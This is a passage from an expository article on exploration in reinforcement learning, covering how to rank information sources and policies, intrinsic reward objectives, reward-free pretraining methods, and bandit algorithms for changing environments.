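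Many pairs of sources have no such ranking, even if they provide the same number of bits. In the earlier example, one trial of lever B was worth less than an equally informative offer to reveal the truth about B with probability 0.17. But if the prior that B is good is 1/2 instead of 0.2, the trial is worth 0.063 per later pull and the offer 0.021. Neither source can reproduce the other, so which is better depends on the decision.

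Blackwell's ordering also doesn't account for what is lost in gathering evidence. The customer's full ranking is better evidence than the name of the favourite, because it includes the favourite, but learning it may not be worth dozens of rounds of inferior displays.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) applies the same idea to whole policies. Under its criterion, policy 1 explores at least as well as policy 2 if someone with only policy 1's history could generate histories with the same probabilities as policy 2's. That person may use random numbers and let policy 1 collect data for as long as they like. Their method must reach any desired accuracy in every world the agent considers possible, without being told which world is real.

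Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

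Inspection is strictly better exploration than play. An agent that inspects can reproduce everything it would have seen in play mode, since it can generate the random digits itself and copy what it heard from the alarm. But the result of the inspection can't be reproduced by playing, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, so in the worst case an agent that plays can only guess.

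| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bonus for rarely seen observations, over at least 64 steps | Plays |
| Surprise, with discounting | Plays |
| Empowerment, the influence of its actions on what it will observe | Plays |
| Information gain, with discounting or a deadline | Inspects |
| Total information gain over unlimited time | Has no preference |

The first three objectives reward the agent for the changing display, although the agent can learn nothing from it. Viteri and colleagues show in separate examples that three other common objectives also favour poor exploration. One rewards an agent for spreading its visits evenly over states, and the best policy under it is to move to a random state that reveals nothing and stay there.

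The last row of the table is less obvious. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm and expects to gain both eventually under either mode. Under the prior in the example, ten silent checks reduce the chance of a later ring to about 1 in 1,000, so an agent that plays soon has almost nothing left to learn on average. It still does much worse by the criterion, which has to hold in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings very late. That strictness suits an agent preparing for any task, but it gives too much weight to a very unlikely case if the agent trusts its prior.

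Rewarding changes in belief can also lead an agent to learn less. In another example, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If its reward is the total absolute change in its probabilities, each bit learned separately is worth 1, for a total of 3, while learning all four at once is worth only 1.875, so the agent chooses to learn only three. Information gain avoids this because four bits are worth 4 whether the agent learns them together or separately.

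Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that explores better always has higher total information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each some probability. If some policy explores at least as well as every other, the policies with the highest information gain are exactly those that do so. Such a policy doesn't always exist. For example, if an agent can read only one of two sealed letters before both burn, neither choice provides the information the other would have.

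Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every improvement in exploration for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. In tests on 22 small sets of worlds, a simplified version beat a measure related to information gain in 18. An earlier test had produced no wins, and they don't claim a general advantage. Their results concern what agents would do if they optimised these objectives perfectly, and give little evidence about what trained agents will do.

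### Training explorers before the task arrives

Plan2Explore trains several models of the environment and rewards the agent for going where they disagree, a common substitute for information gain in large neural networks. The agent plans by imagining short sequences of steps, but the bonus is calculated separately for each step. A plan that examines the same uncertain part of the environment at every step can therefore earn the full bonus each time, although the agent would learn little from the second look.

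Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this by subtracting the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. The reward for step t is

log(disagreement at t + noise − overlap with earlier steps).

Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 4 and the noise is 1. If the agent would learn different things from them, each adds log 5, or 1.61. If it would learn exactly the same thing from both, the overlap of 16/5 reduces the second step's disagreement to 0.8, so that step adds only log 1.8, or 0.59.

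Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on 12 tasks, without giving the agents any task reward. Theirs had the highest overall score. In one maze with many rooms, their agent reached the goal about ten times as often as an agent using Plan2Explore. When the researchers added a noisy television to the three maze tasks, five of the six competing methods almost never succeeded. On one maze without the television, though, an agent rewarded for visiting varied states succeeded about twice as often as theirs.

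These scores measure what the agents reached while exploring, not whether they would learn a later task faster. Other researchers have tested that directly. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, consider agents that see a reward only when they reach a goal, so they can't add rewards to old data. Such an agent needs a policy that explores well. Novelty bonuses may not produce one, because places stop being novel once the agent has visited them. For example, an agent may discover a whole building during training but end up with a policy that stays in one corner.

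Their method, ROVER, instead trains a single policy to spread its time widely. In the simplest case, it minimises the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state. An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 0.25, while one that stays in a single room scores 1. The method also treats all unexplored territory as one imaginary state with its own penalty. Without this, the model predicts nothing for unfamiliar actions, so the agent treats them as having no penalty and alternates between expanding into new rooms and losing track of old ones. In navigation tasks, ROVER covered the environment more evenly than standard methods and gave agents a better start on later tasks.

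*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains an agent on goals that the system sets for itself. One network searches for difficult goals, and another learns to achieve them over several attempts. The system prioritizes goals of medium difficulty, measured by how often the agent still fails after it has had time to adapt. Training therefore keeps goals that look impossible on the first attempt but that the agent can learn to reach.

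In grid worlds with four or six rooms, this training helped agents explore and adapt to new goals, rules and maps. They did better than both agents that learned from scratch and agents pretrained to develop distinguishable skills. But the designer had to decide what could count as a goal, so even without a task reward, the agent's preparation reflected the designer's expectations about its future tasks. By default, a goal was a particular number of each kind of object in the grid. That is a reasonable guess if later tasks involve combining objects, but a poor one if they depend on where the objects are.

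These experiments also clearly separate preparation from the task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) finds the same limitation in its review of the wider evidence. Studies usually test exploration itself, test later tasks after a separate training phase, or rely on memory that resets between episodes. They provide little evidence about agents that must keep working while their tasks change.

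### When old information loses its value

If an environment keeps changing, an agent can run out of useful things to learn and later need to explore again. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins, where heads pays $1. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and one toss shows which. But after each step, the second coin has a 99% chance of being replaced with a new coin of unknown type.

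The agent should never toss the second coin, because even if it lands heads, the next toss has only a 50.5% chance of paying. Thompson sampling explores as if what it learns will stay true, so it tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents per step, compared with 99 cents for always tossing the first coin.

Slower replacement changes the answer. The table shows how long an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should wait after tails before trying the second coin again.

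| Chance of replacement per step | Best wait after tails |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never tries again |
| 0.01% | About 2,000 steps |
| 0.1% | About 700 steps |
| 0.5% | About 400 steps |
| 1% | About 700 steps |
| Above about 1% | Never tries the coin at all |

At 0.1%, for example, the agent waits about 700 steps after each tails before tossing the second coin again. By then there is a 25% chance that the coin is a good one, and the possible gain justifies a toss. If it lands heads, the agent keeps tossing it for about 2,000 steps on average before it next lands tails. The length of the wait depends on how fast the agent's knowledge goes out of date. If change is very fast, the agent doesn't seek information at all, because it can't use what it learns for long enough.

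The amount of information to learn also keeps growing. If the second coin never changed, there would be one bit to learn about which coin is better. A 0.1% chance of replacement at each step adds 0.0062 bits per step, or about 6,200 bits over a million steps. A 99% chance adds almost a full bit per step, although none of those bits is worth using a toss to learn.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) uses this rate to extend the earlier regret bound to changing environments. If the information ratio is at most λ and the sequence of best actions adds h units of entropy per round, the average regret per round is at most √(λh). The bound can be loose. For coins with a 0.1% chance of replacement, the bound on Thompson sampling's regret is about 0.066 per step, but an agent that never tried the second coin would lose only 0.005.

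This bound depends on how often the best action changes, which can be much less often than the environment does. Min and Russo simulate a test of two versions of a website. Visitors' behaviour fluctuates rapidly, but the fluctuations affect both versions equally, while the difference between the versions changes slowly. In one run of 1,000 rounds, the better version changed only five times. Thompson sampling's regret depended on the slow changes and hardly at all on the fast ones. When the best action changes too fast to follow, Min and Russo suggest aiming for a good-enough action that changes less often.

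Liu, Kuang and Van Roy propose predictive sampling, a version of Thompson sampling that gives less weight to information that will soon be out of date. The agent samples a plausible sequence of future rewards and uses it to estimate the reward available now. If the second coin will almost certainly be replaced, its future results imply little about its next toss, so the agent has little reason to try it. Predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in all of their simulations. In further experiments in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), its advantage was larger when information went out of date faster.

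Whether an agent can finish preparing for unknown tasks therefore depends on what changes. If only the reward changes, data about how the environment works remain valid, so after reward-free exploration the agent can plan for each new reward without exploring again. In the shop, a customer's ranking stays useful however often products sell out. If the customer's tastes change, the ranking goes out of date, and the shop has to decide again whether learning a better one is worth the lost sales.
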